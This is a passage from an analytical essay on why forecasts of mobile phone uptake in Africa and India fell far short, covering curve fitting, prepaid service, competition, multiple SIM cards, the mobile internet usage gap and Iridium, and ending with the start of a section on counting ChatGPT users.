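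A narrow interval did not guarantee an accurate forecast either. The lowest ceiling that survived Kim's filter, in the Bass group, was 3.5 subscriptions per 100 people, although Africa as a whole had already reached about 6 per 100 in 2003. The interval measures how tightly the data fit a particular curve, assuming the curve is the right one and conditions stay the same.

The countries that dropped out were mostly poor. The 49 in the logistic group had an average income of about $18,000 a head, compared with $13,000 for all 160, and Kim was left with too few developing countries to analyse separately. Phones had arrived later in poor countries and were still spreading fast, so the data hadn't yet begun to level off. The curves therefore worked worst in the countries where forecasts had been furthest off.

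Kim concluded that mobile phones might not reach everyone in some countries if past patterns continued. Of the 49 logistic ceilings, 28 were below 100 subscriptions per 100 people. Even a ceiling of 100 wouldn't have meant a phone for everyone, since some people hold several SIM cards, so Kim's caution was reasonable. But the ceilings it was based on were already proving wrong when Kim wrote.

### Where curves forecast well

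Bass's supporters can reasonably reply that the S-shape is one of the more dependable patterns in marketing. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, researchers have found the Bass pattern repeatedly, for many products and in many countries. A textbook chapter, *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, gives video recorders in the 1980s and answering machines as cases where a few early years of sales led to a very good forecast.

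Both of those are household goods, and a forecaster who knows the number of households has a good idea of the highest possible ceiling. Lilien and colleagues similarly advise forecasters in general to set the ceiling from outside the sales data, for example with a survey of what people intend to buy, and to use the sales figures only to estimate p and q. The ceiling is the parameter that is hardest to estimate from early data.

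Vanston and Rogers, who made the best American forecast of the 1990s, took their ceiling from the number of fixed lines, and their 1995 curve was only a year late. That ceiling was too low in the long run, but for six years it was high enough not to matter. Singh also used an outside benchmark, the level in rich countries, to set the ceiling. The forecast was still much too low after five years, because a good ceiling helps only if the growth rate is also right.

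Outside information can also help estimate the growth rate. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch. Products that waited longer tended to have a lower p and to reach their sales peak later. Including this time significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life.

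A more common method is to borrow p and q from a similar product. Lilien and colleagues warn that this tends to make forecasts too optimistic, because most products with published curves succeeded. For mobile phones it would have made forecasts too low. The average q in the 1990 review was 0.38, but q for mobile phones was higher in five of the six countries that Kumar and colleagues studied: India (0.57), Germany (0.58), Brazil (0.60), the United States (0.68) and Russia (0.78). In China it was 0.34.

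While a market is still far from its ceiling, a q of 0.38 means growth of about 46 per cent a year, and India's q of 0.57 means about 76 per cent. After five years, the first market would be nearly 7 times its original size and the second about 17 times. Like the old averages, research on poorer countries suggested slow growth. In 2002 Talukdar and colleagues studied six products and found that developing countries had lower ceilings and took longer to reach peak sales.

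Forecasts one or two years ahead were usually much more accurate, as with the ITU's forecast for Africa in 2007, though a price war can make even these wrong, as happened with Informa's. For longer horizons, the fitted curves did best once a market had grown large. But Lilien and colleagues acknowledge that by the time there are enough sales figures to estimate the model well, the company has already made its most important investment decisions.

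## Why demand outran the forecasts

Singh and Kim fitted their curves to counts of phones, which don't show why people bought them. A new licence, a cheaper tariff or a new way of paying affects the counts only after customers have responded to it. Nigeria went through all three changes in about four years, starting from almost no mobile phones.

### Nigeria, 1999 to 2004

In 1999 Nigeria had 25,000 mobile subscribers and more than 120 million people. That year, after decades of mostly military rule, it elected a government that opened telecommunications to private companies. The government licensed three mobile operators in 2001 and a fourth in 2002, according to the ITU's 2004 report, and by the end of 2003 the country had 3.1 million subscribers.

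Most of Nigeria's early mobile subscribers had little alternative. NITEL, the state telephone company, mainly served the cities, and in 2002 it charged $75 to connect a line. Mobile service was expensive too. MTN, the biggest operator, earned an average of $69 a month from each customer in 2002, about three times what Vodacom earned in South Africa. Even so, Nigerians wanted more service than the networks could carry, so the operators stopped selling prepaid packages for about six months from late 2002. The first wave of growth probably came largely from people who could have paid for a telephone years earlier.

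Prices fell after Globacom, which held the fourth licence, opened in August 2003 and charged by the second. Its customers could spread the cost of joining, paying 2,999 naira ($23) at the start and another 4,000 naira ($31) out of their airtime over three months. Its rivals MTN and Econet soon cut their tariffs by about 20 per cent and began charging by the second as well. By April 2004 Globacom had some 700,000 subscribers, a fifth of the market.

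Nigeria's mobile subscriptions almost tripled during 2004. Competition probably caused much of the growth, but the operators must also have enlarged the networks that had been full a year earlier, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed.

### The shortage of fixed lines

The state monopolies had left many people who could afford a telephone unable to get one. In Kenya 110,000 people were on the waiting list for a fixed line in 2002 and could expect to wait more than ten years. By the end of 2003 the country had 1.6 million mobile subscribers, 14 times the number of people on the list. Across Africa the ITU counted 2.6 million people waiting in 2002, although Nigeria and several other countries reported no figure. Africa's mobile operators signed up more than 2.6 million people in an average quarter of 2003.

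So the registered shortage accounts for only a small part of the growth. The rest came from people who had never applied, as Tarjanne had suspected in 1994, and from people who wanted a telephone only on the terms mobile operators offered.

Researchers disagree about whether a lack of fixed lines made mobile phones spread faster. Kalba found that across 25 emerging markets in 2006, countries with more fixed lines also had more mobiles. The correlation was about 0.7, as strong as the one across Africa. Kalba offered three reasons: people who use a telephone at work know how useful it is, every fixed telephone is one more place from which to call a mobile, and a mobile operator can rent the fixed company's long-distance network. But Kalba also cites Philip Howard, who found in a study of 200 countries that a large older network held back the development of information technology in general.

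A third answer is that fixed lines made no difference. Burki and Aslam (2000), in *The Role of Digital Technology and Regulations...*, fitted a logistic curve to 223 yearly observations from 25 Asian countries between 1986 and 1998. Neither fixed lines per head nor GDP per head had a significant effect once the model gave each country its own starting point and growth rate. That may also be the best reading of Kalba's correlation, which doesn't separate fixed lines from income even though richer countries had more of both kinds of phone. Either way, having few fixed lines didn't set a low limit on the number of mobile phones. The Democratic Republic of Congo went from 10,000 fixed lines in 2000 to nearly 3 million mobile subscribers in 2005.

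### Prepaid cards and per-second billing

A traditional mobile contract lasted one or two years and required a credit check and a monthly payment. Prepaid service replaced the contract with software that stores a balance and deducts the cost of each call. It suited people who earned cash irregularly, and Kalba thought that without it mobile phones might have reached fewer than half as many people.

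According to Kalba, the industry at first saw prepaid as a solution for the 10 to 20 per cent of customers who had trouble with credit checks. But by 2006 there were more than 1.5 billion prepaid accounts. Prepaid made up 92 per cent of subscriptions in countries with a GDP per head below $3,000, and 43 per cent in countries above $30,000.

Those percentages show who used prepaid, but not how many of them would otherwise have gone without a phone. Kenya offers a closer comparison, because two companies sold to the same population on different terms. Joseph told Gabel that Safaricom launched with prepaid service and no forms, while its competitor, Kencell, sold contracts. Safaricom charged by the second and Kencell by the minute, so Kencell billed a 61-second call as two minutes. At the same price per minute, someone making 20-second calls could make three times as many for the same money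 if charged by the second.

Safaricom also sold cheap handsets and ran a free helpline day and night. Joseph was describing his own success, and he admitted that nobody knew at the time whether these choices would work. Some of Safaricom's customers would have gone to Kencell without Safaricom, so its lead over Kencell overstates how much prepaid enlarged the market.

By early 2008, mobile phones had spread well beyond the rich in some African countries. *Mobile Telephony Access and Usage in Africa* (Chabossou, Stork and colleagues, 2008) used household surveys of about 22,000 people in 17 countries, held in late 2007 and early 2008. In Kenya, 79 per cent of the richest quarter of adults had a mobile phone or an active SIM card, compared with 42 per cent of other adults. The poorer three-quarters therefore made up about six in ten Kenyan owners. Their share was about two-thirds in South Africa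 but only about a fifth in Ethiopia, where 1 per cent of them had a phone. According to the ITU, early investors such as Telecel, which opened Africa's first mobile network in 1987, had mostly looked for rich customers.

Chabossou and colleagues estimated that income and education greatly raised a person's chance of owning a phone, while age and gender had little effect. Among phone owners, spending on phones rose by less than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income, so poorer users spent a larger share of their income on them.

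Kalba found the same pattern between countries. Spending on mobile service was 0.8 to 1.6 per cent of income in rich markets and 1.9 to 3.9 per cent in emerging ones. A forecaster who applied the rich countries' share to a poor country would have underestimated spending by a factor of about 2.4.

### Free incoming calls

In many countries only the caller pays for a mobile call. The caller's telephone company passes part of the charge, called a termination fee, to the company that delivers the call. A customer whose balance has run out can still receive calls for a while, and the operator earns money on those calls.

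Kalba's figures give a rough idea of what incoming calls were worth to mobile operators. Fixed-line companies paid them an average of about 9 cents a minute in 1999. A customer who bought a $10 card every six months paid the operator $1.67 a month. If that customer also received 100 to 300 minutes of calls a month, the fees came to $9 to $27. This is a best case, because calls between two customers of the same operator earn no fee. Still, an operator that judged customers only by the cards they bought would have turned away people it could serve at a profit.

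The money came largely from callers on fixed lines, and Kenya's fixed-line company complained that it couldn't cover its costs at the rates it had to pay. Regulators set the size of the transfer. Nigeria's regulator cut the fee for calls to mobiles from 14.3 to 9.1 cents a minute in December 2003. In India, by contrast, mobile operators had paid fixed-line companies to deliver calls and received no such payment in return. *Cellular Mobile in India* (Gupta, 2011) describes how the regulator introduced the rule that the caller pays, a change often credited with a sharp rise in subscribers.

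### Licences and competition

The Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia were among the poorest countries in Africa in 2003, with incomes of around $100 a head. Congo had three private GSM operators and 1.9 mobile subscribers per 100 people. Ethiopia had one operator, run by the state telephone company, and 0.14 subscribers per 100 people. The ITU attributed the gap to competition. Kalba's correlation would have predicted the opposite, because Ethiopia had 435,000 fixed lines and Congo had 10,000.

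Two countries can differ in many ways, but larger comparisons also generally found higher uptake in countries with more operators. Kalba found that at the end of 2002 Latin American countries with one mobile operator averaged 8.8 subscribers per 100 people. Those with two averaged 13.1, and those with three or more averaged 21.6. Adjusting for income widened the gap between one operator and two and narrowed the gap between two and three or more. Among 24 emerging markets in 2006, penetration was highest in those with three operators. It was lower in those with five or more, but those countries had only about half the income of countries with three or four, which may explain much of the drop.

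Gruber and Verboven's *The diffusion of mobile telecommunication services in the European Union* fitted logistic curves to mobile adoption in the member states. It found that competition mattered and, in the working-paper version, that the change from analogue to digital networks mattered more. Their worldwide study, *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation* (2001), found that competition speeds up adoption strongly when it arrives and only weakly afterwards.

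Burki and Aslam conclude that competition played a dominant role in Asia once networks were digital, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In their main estimates, a second digital operator lowers a country's growth coefficient by 1.17, nearly half the typical value of about 2.5. The effect turns positive only when they drop the separate growth rates for each country. Their estimate that 41 per cent of the population would eventually adopt mobile phones also looks too low. By Gupta's figures, India had 43 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2009 and China had 56, although some people held more than one.

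Counting operators can also mislead because a monopoly may react before a rival enters the market. Sudan's mobile company cut its prices and extended its network before the government awarded a second licence in November 2003, and Sudan was among the ten fastest-growing markets in Africa between 2000 and 2003.

If demand rises sharply when competition reaches a market, a forecaster needs to know how much competition is still to come. At the end of 2003 about a dozen African countries still had a mobile monopoly and 23 had only two operators. In India, a fourth operator entered each region from 2001, and the last big price war didn't begin until 2009, when Tata Teleservices started charging by the second. In the financial year 2009–10 the number of Indian telephone connections grew by 44 per cent and the industry's revenue by 2.4 per cent, so revenue per connection fell by about 29 per cent.

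### Cheaper networks and handsets

Africa adopted GSM, the standard that European governments had agreed on, more completely than any other region outside Europe. African operators could therefore buy equipment that manufacturers were already making in large numbers for rich countries. In 2003 Nigeria's regulator estimated the investment needed at $350 for each mobile subscriber and $812.50 for each fixed line. Kelly's figure for a fixed line in the mid-1990s was about $1,500.

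*Diffusion of digital mobile telephony* (Rouvinen, 2006) fitted a Gompertz curve to developed and developing countries and found that competition between technical standards slowed adoption, while competition between companies sped it up. Other things being equal, digital phones spread about as fast in developing countries as in developed ones. The working-paper version, which covers 200 countries in the 1990s, adds that starting late was an advantage. Talukdar and colleagues had found the opposite on average across six products, including mobile phones, so a forecaster who relied on that average could have misjudged how mobile phones would spread.

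Burki and Aslam, by contrast, found no significant effect of digital technology on the speed of adoption in Asia. Several countries in their sample introduced it only in 1997 or 1998, so the study had at most two years of data on its effect there. Kenya's experience is closer to Gruber and Verboven's result. Its analogue network, which opened in 1993, had only 20,000 subscribers at the end of 1999, according to Blycroft's *African Mobile Factbook 2008* (2008), which attributes the low number to expensive handsets and calls.

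Handsets became much cheaper in the mid-2000s. The GSM Association's Emerging Market Handset programme, begun in 2005, pooled demand from operators in poor countries, and Motorola's wholesale price fell to about $30. In 2007 Vodafone announced phones for South Africa at about $25 and $45. India had already cut the import duty on handsets to 5 per cent, and Motorola launched an Indian-made model at 1,700 rupees, a little under $40.

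These phones came too late to explain why growth sped up in Africa. Blycroft reports that operators expected the programme's handsets at the beginning of 2006. By the GSMA's count, growth had already risen from 43 per cent in 2003 to 64 per cent in 2005, and fell to 48 per cent in 2006. The cheap handsets may have kept growth from falling faster. Before they arrived, people relied partly on subsidised or second-hand phones. In 2004 the ITU noted the trade in inexpensive used handsets and wanted donors to send more of them from rich countries.

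### Shared phones

Sharing let people use a phone before they could afford one. South Africa required its mobile operators to install 29,500 community telephones. They did so within five years and later added almost 10,000 more. Uganda required MTN to install 2,000 payphones in five years, and MTN installed 2,500 in two. Uganda also copied Grameenphone's village scheme, with a solar panel or a car battery included for places without electricity.

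The effect of phone sharing on subscriptions is uncertain. Someone who makes calls on a neighbour's phone learns what a phone is good for, and may then buy one. But two hundred villagers who share a phone may be content with a single subscription. Kalba reports communal phones at the edge of the Sahara with several hundred users each, but leaves open whether sharing leads to ownership or replaces it. Sharing therefore helps explain why more people used phones than forecasters expected, but it is a weaker explanation of why more people bought them.

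### What forecasters could have known

Some of these causes were visible from the start, governments decided others, and the rest were new products.

| Cause | Kind | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of fixed lines | Existing condition | Visible in waiting lists by 1990 |
| Cheaper digital network equipment | Existing trend | From the early 1990s |
| Shared phones | Existing practice, later new services | South Africa from 1994, Bangladesh from 1997 |
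| New licences | Political decision | Nigeria 2001, many other countries earlier or later |
| Free incoming calls and termination fees | Political decision | India in the early 2000s |
| Lower taxes on handsets | Political decision | India in the early 2000s |
| Prepaid service | New product | Mexico 1992, South Africa 1996 |
| Per-second billing | New product | Kenya 2000, Nigeria 2003, India 2009 |
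| Handsets at about $30 wholesale | New product | From about 2005 |

A forecaster in 1993 could have known about the shortage and the falling cost of equipment, but little else. Prepaid service had only just begun in northern Mexico, where it had faltered, and most African governments had not yet licensed a competitor. The first forecasts for Vodacom and for India's private networks date from this period, so it is hard to blame their makers for missing the effects of prepaid service and competition.

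By May 2004 almost everything in the table had happened somewhere. The foreword to the ITU's report credits the boom to new operators and prepaid cards, the two causes that later writers name most often. Yet the report forecast that, even at best, growth would fall by almost half. It seems to assume that the figures already reflected the full effect of the new licences and prepaid cards. But Globacom was nine months old, and less than half the people of sub-Saharan Africa lived within range of a mobile signal.

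Politics can't explain the underestimate either. The ITU's higher scenarios already assumed lower taxes and more competition, yet the outcome was 2.8 times the highest figure. Not every government helped, either. In Kenya, according to Joseph, 26 per cent of what customers paid for airtime went in tax, and the market still outgrew its forecasts.

Demand was hard to forecast partly because the causes of growth multiplied each other's effects. Free incoming calls made a customer who spent $1.67 a month worth having, prepaid cards made it possible to sign that customer up, and competition gave operators a reason to do so. Ethiopia could buy the same equipment and handsets as its neighbours, but they did little good without a competing operator. A forecaster who judged each change separately would have expected most of them to have modest effects.

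### Caution as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that the forecasters expected higher demand but chose low numbers because lenders punish a company that misses its plan. The ratios in the tables would then reflect caution rather than what the forecasters believed.

Caution surely explains some of the gap, but not the low forecasts from Motorola, Ericsson and the GSM Association, which all had reason to be optimistic.

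Even if Safaricom's managers privately expected twice the 400,000 customers in their plan, the outcome was almost four times what they expected. A deliberately cautious plan could explain the whole miss only if they had expected 3 million customers in 2005, but the company said that year that it had hoped to reach that number by 2020.

Operators' behaviour is further evidence that the low forecasts were mistaken beliefs rather than safety margins. A company that privately expects a surge in customers has good reason to order enough equipment, since it loses sales when its network is full. Vodacom instead had to rush to put up base stations it hadn't expected to need, and Nigeria's operators turned customers away for half a year. Shortage of money may explain some of this, especially at Safaricom, but money was short there partly because investors mistakenly doubted the market itself.

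India's first private operators made the opposite mistake and bid more for their licences than they could pay. Gupta writes that in 1999 the government had to let them pay a share of revenue instead. Auctions tend to pick the most optimistic bidders, so these companies may not have been typical, but their bids show that not everyone in the industry was cautious.

The most harmful effect of cautious planning was that it made low forecasts look correct. An operator that expects few customers builds a small network, and growth slows once that network is full. This happened in Nigeria shortly before the ITU made its 2004 forecast.

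Forecasters who knew the causes of growth made smaller errors, but their forecasts were still too low. In February 2008 Blycroft listed prepaid service, new operators, community phones and cheap GSM networks as the reasons for Africa's growth, and forecast 502 million subscribers for 2010 and 538 million for 2011. The GSMA counted 553 million and 649 million, 1.1 and 1.2 times the forecasts. Blycroft had expected poverty to slow growth to 4 per cent by 2012.

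## What did not repeat: double-counted users, mobile internet and satellite phones

The African and Indian totals used so far are counts of SIM cards. By 2010 many people in both places had more than one card, so the forecasts look worse against these totals than they would against a count of people.

### Several cards per person

In late 2012 the GSMA published its first estimates of how many people used the world's mobile connections, based on three years of research in 39 countries. Its announcement put the number of unique subscribers at 3.2 billion, with an average of 1.85 SIM cards each. GSMA Intelligence's *Two thirds of Africans yet to join the mobile revolution* put the number in Africa at 356 million, or 33 per cent of the population, with an average of 1.96 cards each.

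Prepaid service let poorer customers into the market, and it also made it easy to sign up twice. People bought cards from more than one operator because the cards cost little and each operator had its own bargains, especially for calls within its own network. Uganda's regulator found that new subscriptions in the first half of 2011/12 came mainly from people buying a second card. MTN Nigeria said only a quarter of new connections in its market came from first-time subscribers.

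By the end of 2015 Africa had 557 million unique subscribers, 46 per cent of the population, and 965 million connections, according to the GSMA's *Number of Unique Mobile Subscribers in Africa Surpasses Half a Billion* (2016). That is an average of 1.73 SIM cards per subscriber.

These counts come too late to test the ITU's 2004 forecast directly. But dividing Africa's 553 million connections in 2010 by 1.96 and by 1.73 connections per person gives a rough range of 282 to 319 million people. That is 1.4 to 1.6 times the ITU's high scenario of 200 million, while the number of connections was 2.8 times that scenario. Only about 80 to 120 million of the 353 million connections above the high scenario represent extra people. On these figures, the number of people with a subscription grew by 27 to 30 per cent a year from 2003, still faster than the 21 per cent in the ITU's most optimistic case.

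The GSMA's earlier allowance for multiple SIM cards, 20 to 40 per cent, was evidently too small. It implies at least 395 million subscribers in Africa in 2010, more than the GSMA counted in 2012.

Figures for sub-Saharan Africa support the lower range. In *Mobile Contribution to Sub-Saharan African Economy Surpasses US$100 Billion*, the GSMA expected the region to have 386 million unique subscribers at the end of 2015, after growth of 13 per cent a year since 2010. That implies about 210 million in 2010. An older series, in its *Sub-Saharan Africa Mobile Economy 2013*, gives 253 million in June 2013 after five years of growth at about 18 per cent a year, which implies about 170 million at the end of 2010. Neither estimate for 2010 includes most of North Africa, which had about 100 million subscribers in 2012.

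India is harder to restate because the GSMA's estimates changed so much. For 2012, it put connections at 76 per 100 people and unique subscribers at 26, or 2.9 cards per subscriber. The GSMA (2016) later put unique subscribers at 47 per cent of the population in 2015, when India had about a billion connections, or about 1.6 cards per subscriber. If both estimates were right, the share of Indians with a subscription would have risen by four-fifths in three years, while the number of connections rose by about a tenth. A change in the GSMA's method is more likely, so the table gives a range based on both figures.

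| Forecast | Ratio by connections | Estimated people | Ratio by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, Africa 2010, high scenario: 200 million | 2.8 | 282 to 319 million | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| ITU, Africa 2010, low scenario: 100 million | 5.5 | 282 to 319 million | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| India's 1999 target for 2010: 15 phones per 100 people | 4.3 | 24 to 41 per 100 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Singh, Indian mobile phones, March 2011: 433 million | 1.9 | 280 to 500 million | 0.6 to 1.2 |

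(The Indian target also covered fixed lines, so its row includes about 3 lines per 100 people.)

The forecast for Africa was still clearly too low, and so was the Indian government's target, but Singh's forecast was now at most slightly too low. The ITU and Singh were both forecasting subscriptions, so the higher ratios are the fair way to judge their methods. Those ratios are a poor guide to how many people took up the phone, and somewhat misleading about traffic, since someone with two SIM cards splits the same calls between them.

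Correcting for double-counted users should change forecasts for single companies less than forecasts for whole countries. A Kenyan with SIM cards from both Safaricom and Kencell was counted only once in each company's total, so most of the 7.5-fold error in the Safaricom forecast came from underestimating the number of customers.

Phone sharing has the opposite effect. In Senegal in 2009 there were 57 connections per 100 people, but the World Bank estimated that 87 per cent of households had a mobile phone, and the average household had nine members. GSMA Intelligence acknowledged that its count left out people who used someone else's phone. A forecast of how many Africans could make a call would therefore have been too low by more than the table suggests.

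### Covered but not online

The *usage gap* is the share of people who live within reach of a mobile internet network but don't use it. It has grown in Africa as the networks have spread. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) gives the figures for the end of 2015 and the end of 2025.

| Share of Africa's population | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses mobile internet on their own device | 14 per cent | 28 per cent |
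| Covered but not using it (usage gap) | 45 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Not covered | 41 per cent | 8 per cent |

Over ten years, mobile internet coverage extended to another third of Africa's population, but the share of people using it rose by only 14 percentage points, which doubled it. Phone subscriptions had spread much faster. About 6 in every 100 Africans had one in 2003, and nearly 30 did in 2010, by the estimate above.

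In the ITU's Africa region, mobile subscriptions already far outnumbered internet users in 2010. There were 41 subscriptions per 100 people, while 9.6 per cent of the population used the internet in any form, according to the ITU's *The World in 2010* (2010).

Coverage no longer explains much of the difference, except in Central Africa, where 24 per cent of people are still uncovered. In East Africa, networks reached 95 per cent of people in 2025, but 72 per cent of the population had coverage and were not online, the largest usage gap of Africa's five regions. In 2004 the ITU thought that coverage might hold back ordinary phone service, but with the internet, operators built the networks and most people within reach did not sign up.

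About 70 per cent of Africans in the usage gap own no mobile device, according to Baburajan. They make up roughly 45 per cent of the continent's population. Even if everyone outside coverage owned a device, ownership would be only about 55 per cent. The GSMA counted 46 per cent of Africans as subscribers in 2015 and expected 54 per cent by 2020. Device ownership and subscriptions are different measures, but the spread of basic phones seems to have slowed sharply after 2015, at about half the population.

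### Why mobile internet spread more slowly

People usually go online with a smartphone. *Accelerating Smartphone Adoption in Africa*, a GSMA study by Okeleke, Andiwal and Borole (2025), reports that only 24 per cent of Africans owned one in 2024, compared with 56 per cent of people worldwide, and gives price as the main reason. The median entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost about $39 in 2024, or 26 per cent of monthly GDP per head, against an average of 16 per cent across low- and middle-income countries.

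At the end of 2025, an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76 per cent of a month's income, according to the GSMA (2026). Prices have since risen because AI data centres are competing for the same memory chips. By the first quarter of 2026 memory cost more than twice as much as it had two quarters earlier, and its price rose another 80 to 90 per cent in the second quarter.

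Price can't be the whole explanation. Basic handsets cost about $30 wholesale around 2005, when African phone subscriptions were growing by more than 60 per cent a year. After two decades of inflation, $39 is probably a lower real price. But the remaining non-users are poorer than the people who bought phones in 2005, and a smartphone also needs a data plan. In 2013 the GSMA found that mobile users in sub-Saharan Africa were spending an average of 15 per cent of their income on mobile service, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in other developing markets. That would have left many of them little to spend on data.

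Using the internet also takes more skill than making a call. A call only requires speech, while most websites and apps require people to read a language that the site supports. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and most are missing from global AI systems, according to the GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026). Reasons for staying offline in GSMA surveys include limited digital skills, too little relevant local content, and worries about fraud and harassment. Okeleke and colleagues also cite poor access to electricity, since a phone is less useful to someone who can rarely charge it.

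A phone was useful as soon as one relative or trader also had one. For many people, the internet becomes worth paying for only when it offers something they can use in their own language, and that takes longer to build.

Okeleke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries and caution that the samples may not represent whole populations. The GSMA is the operators' trade body, and its members gain from lower handset taxes, so it has an interest in stressing price. Its best evidence comes from South Africa, which dropped a 9 per cent duty on cheap smartphones in April 2025. According to the GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026), monthly sales of entry-level models were about 250,000 in March 2025, just before the change, and had reached about 460,000 by the following February. But some buyers may have delayed purchases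 in March to wait for the cut, and an 80 per cent rise seems large for the removal of a 9 per cent duty.

Instalment plans may do for smartphones some of what prepaid did for calls. Safaricom has financed more than 2 million smartphones in Kenya since 2020, with payments from 20 shillings ($0.15) a day. Its phone service grew faster at the start, signing up 3 million customers in its first five years, when the company was much smaller.

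Growth is slowing globally too. About 160 million people began using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024. The GSMA counts 3.1 billion people in the worldwide usage gap and warned in September 2026 that they would miss out on AI services as well.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Economists have found the same split between early arrival and shallow use across many technologies. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries, from mechanical spinning to the internet. For each technology and country, they used the diffusion curve to estimate how long after its invention the technology arrived (the adoption lag) and how much of it the country ended up using, given its income (the intensity of use).

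The gap between rich and poor countries in how long new technologies take to arrive has narrowed. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while the internet took roughly a decade. But the gap in how intensively Western countries and the rest use technologies has widened for newer ones. In Comin and Mestieri's model, slow arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain most of it in the twentieth.

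Comin and Mestieri's estimates depend on a model that gives a technology's diffusion curve the same basic shape in every country. A country whose curve is still rising could look like one that will stay low. The same problem spoiled many of Kim's estimated ceilings. Their finding describes a broad pattern, so single technologies can depart from it. Mobile phones in Africa and India seem to, judged by connections. In 2012 Africa had 68 connections per 100 people, about half of Europe's 135. It had 33 unique subscribers per 100 people, somewhat less than half of Europe's 76. Africa is further behind on mobile internet and smartphones, as Comin and Mestieri's pattern would suggest.

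The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, also greatly overestimated the spread of mobile internet in Africa, although its 2004 forecast of African subscribers had been far too low. In 2016 it expected the number of Africans using mobile internet to rise from 300 million, a quarter of the population, to 550 million, or 41 per cent, in 2020. In 2025 the figure was 28 per cent. Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because the GSMA's current series puts 2015 at only 14 per cent. But the GSMA had forecast a gain of 16 percentage points in five years, and its current series shows a gain of 14 points in ten.

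### Satellite phones

Motorola, whose forecasts for ordinary mobile phones were too low, overestimated demand for satellite phones. Its engineers conceived Iridium, a telephone service using 66 satellites in low orbit, in the late 1980s, when cellular coverage was patchy and national networks were incompatible. The system cost about $5 billion and opened in November 1998. According to press reports, Iridium aimed to have about 500,000 customers by the end of 1999.

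*Learning from Corporate Mistakes* (Finkelstein and Sanford, 2000) reports that an Iridium handset cost $3,000 and calls cost $3 to $8 a minute. Iridium had about 10,000 subscribers in April 1999 and 20,000 in August, when its lenders required 52,000. The August figure was about 40% of the lenders' minimum and 4% of Iridium's year-end goal, which was still four months away. Iridium filed for bankruptcy that month, and a group of investors bought the system for $25 million in 2000.

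Iridium's forecast was too high while the others were too low, but partly for the same reason. Iridium expected its customers to be business travellers who went where cellular phones didn't work. By 1998 most of the places they visited had GSM networks, with small handsets that worked indoors, which Iridium's generally did not. Anyone who underestimated the spread of ordinary mobile phones would have overestimated the need for satellite ones.

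Iridium also had to build the whole system before it could serve its first customer. Safaricom and Vodacom could add masts as customers came, so a low forecast caused them some congestion, while a high forecast bankrupted Iridium. Projects that need all their money up front also need a high forecast to raise it.

### The first 3G networks

Third-generation (3G) networks, built to carry data as well as calls, also disappointed at first. In 2000, at the height of the technology boom, Britain's auction of 3G licences raised about £22 billion and Germany's about €50 billion. The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo opened the first large commercial service, FOMA, in October 2001. It forecast 1.38 million FOMA subscribers by March 2003, cut that to 320,000 in late 2002, and ended with about 330,000, or 24% of the original forecast. Early handsets were bulky, their batteries ran down quickly, and coverage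 was thin outside the cities.

A year later FOMA had about 3 million subscribers. The ITU estimated that there were 940 million 3G subscriptions worldwide by the end of 2010. DoCoMo was right that customers would move to 3G, but it expected them to do so six months to a year too early. In a fast-growing market, an error of that size is enough to make a forecast four times too high. Timing errors can also make forecasts too low. At the rate Africa's connections grew from 2003 to 2010, a forecast that ran two years late would have predicted half the actual number.

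### Technology forecasts in general

Collections of famous forecasts can't show how often forecasters err on the low side. People repeat the story of the 900,000 phones because the forecast was so wrong, but they don't repeat stories of forecasts that were 20 per cent too high. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by scoring whole sets of forecasts.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, gathered several hundred dated forecasts from government, industry and academic documents and checked whether and when the predicted events happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Of the nine characteristics tested, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, as they did for Africa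 and India. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, but experts named more events that eventually took place.

Older studies found more optimism in forecasts. *Megamistakes* (Schnaars, 1989) reviewed decades of forecasts for new products and growth markets, mostly from the business press, and found that most had failed, usually because the forecaster had overrated the technology and given too little thought to what buyers would pay for. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel scored the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half to have been good, timely forecasts, but about 80 per cent of those on computing and communications.

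The studies disagree partly because they sampled different forecasts. A list of things that will exist by 2000 can be wrong only by being too optimistic, and business magazines seldom print forecasts that a product will sell poorly. Fye and colleagues used a broader set, so their study is the better guide to the direction of errors, but they measured dates, not numbers of users. None of the three studies supports a general rule that forecasters underestimate new technologies. In the two that compared fields, forecasts about computing were more accurate than average, which makes the mobile phone misses look even more unusual.

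## AI use and the forecasts made of it, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so only the short-range forecasts of AI uptake have reached their target dates. Checking them requires a count of users, and the published counts differ by almost a factor of two. As with SIM cards, much of the difference comes from what each source counts.

### What the companies count

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. It had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. By early December more than 100 million of them were paying, according to a company briefing reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

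A weekly user is roughly an account that someone used in the past seven days. A person with a personal account and a work account probably counts twice, and a family sharing one account counts once. Double-counting is probably smaller than it was for SIM cards, because people bought second cards to get cheaper calls, while a second free account saves them little money.

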